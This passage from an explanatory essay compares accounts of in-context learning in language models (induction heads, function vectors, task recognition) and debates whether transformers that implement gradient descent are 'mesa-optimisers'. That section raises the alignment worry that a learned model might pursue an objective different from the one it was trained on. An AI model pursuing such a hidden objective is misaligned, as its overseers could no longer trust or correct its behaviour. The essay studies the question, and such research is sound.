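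### Induction heads, function vectors and known tasks

There are at least three other accounts of how language models use examples, and each has experiments on real language models behind it.

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model now reads "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. It relies on a head in a previous layer that links each token to the one before it, the same pairing step that appeared in the synthetic sequences. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. When they disabled attention heads one at a time in small attention-only models, disabling induction heads reduced this measure, while disabling most other heads increased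 it. The increase occurs because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context. They also warn that the contributions of different heads do not add up, because one head can partly cover for another.

Function vectors are a second candidate. Work in 2023 by Todd and colleagues and by Hendel and colleagues suggests that a model compresses the examples into a single vector that represents the task, such as "give the capital", and that this vector steers its answer. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the two accounts by disabling either the heads that carry function vectors or the induction heads. Disabling the function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more. The two sets of heads overlap little, but function-vector heads also score fairly high on measures of induction, so the two kinds aren't sharply distinct.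 The finding doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured prediction over long stretches of text.

Like the weight vector in a regression, a function vector summarises what the examples show about the task. But a regression builds its weights from the labels, while a function vector may only point to something the model can already do.

In the third account, the examples indicate which already learned task the model should perform, and this must be at least part of the explanation. When a model continues "India:" with "New Delhi" after seeing two other capitals, no procedure could have worked out the answer from "Washington D.C." and "Buenos Aires". In the label-flipping experiment in *Bigger Is Safer*, one Qwen model stayed fairly accurate even with more than half of the labels in its prompt flipped. A learner that relied on those labels alone should be wrong more often than right,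 so this model was drawing heavily on what it had learned about the task in training.

The same experiment suggests that labels also matter, since accuracy did eventually fall. Pan and colleagues (2023), cited by Shen and colleagues, accordingly treat recognising a task and learning one as separate abilities. If language models do regression at all, they most plausibly do it when learning a task, on prompts such as lists of numbers where prior knowledge can't supply the answer.

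### Are these models mesa-optimisers?

People who work on AI alignment took an interest in this research because of the term "mesa-optimiser". It means a learned model that is itself an optimiser, and the worry is that such a model might pursue a different objective from the one used to train it. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first paper that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers".

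Whether these transformers count as mesa-optimizers depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term, require a system to search through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". In the Alignment Forum discussion *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the commenter nostalgebraist objected that these transformers contain no such objective. They carry out the gradient step for squared error, but they have no part that one could change to make them minimise something else.

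This objection is right for a single layer. The squared error ½(w · x − y)² has gradient −yx at w = 0, but so does the loss −y(w · x), which keeps falling as predictions with the correct sign grow and so has no minimum. One gradient step from zero is the same for both, so the layer's computation doesn't determine which loss it is "optimising". The case for calling this optimisation is stronger for deeper networks that keep reducing a residual, because their behaviour favours squared error over the linear loss, but that objective is still fixed in the weights.

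Others in the discussion replied that a definition of an optimiser that covers only power-seeking agents with goals in the outside world is too strict, because it would exclude even the gradient descent that trains neural networks. They added that the ability to change objectives comes in degrees, so a circuit that could switch between three losses would be hard to classify. Both sides accepted that the models in the paper are not such agents. The models' objective concerns the fit to a handful of numbers in a prompt. The results do undermine the view that a trained network could never contain an optimisation procedure. In the same discussion, von Oswald limited the claim of a mechanistic understanding to attention-only transformers on the simple problems studied.

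A longer critique, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, challenges both the regression paper and the one by Dai and colleagues. Its author asks how a GPT model would work out from a natural-language prompt what loss to minimise, and whether it would do so for every prompt, which neither paper answers. The author also points out that Dai and colleagues built into their comparison most of the properties they list as common to prompting and fine-tuning. On the internal similarity scores, the author suggests that any two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than they resemble noise. Deutch and colleagues went further by finding the similarity in untrained networks, which could not learn in context.

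The essay claims too much about the regression results when it describes linear attention as equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. That description makes the match with gradient descent look almost inevitable, but the layer's output is cubic in its tokens, and most settings of its weights do not give a gradient step. The finding was that training arrives at weights that do.

The author also suspects that GD++ is a method with spare parameters, invented to fit the data, and asks why it appears in two-layer models but never in one-layer models. Transforming the inputs helps only if a later layer uses them, so a single layer gains nothing from it. Ahn and colleagues later reached a similar transformation by analysing the pretraining loss, so GD++ is not only a fit to the data.

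The essay counts softmax attention as a failure unless it matches a gradient step exactly. That is fair for a single head, but the trained pairs of heads that He and colleagues examined come very close to an exact match.
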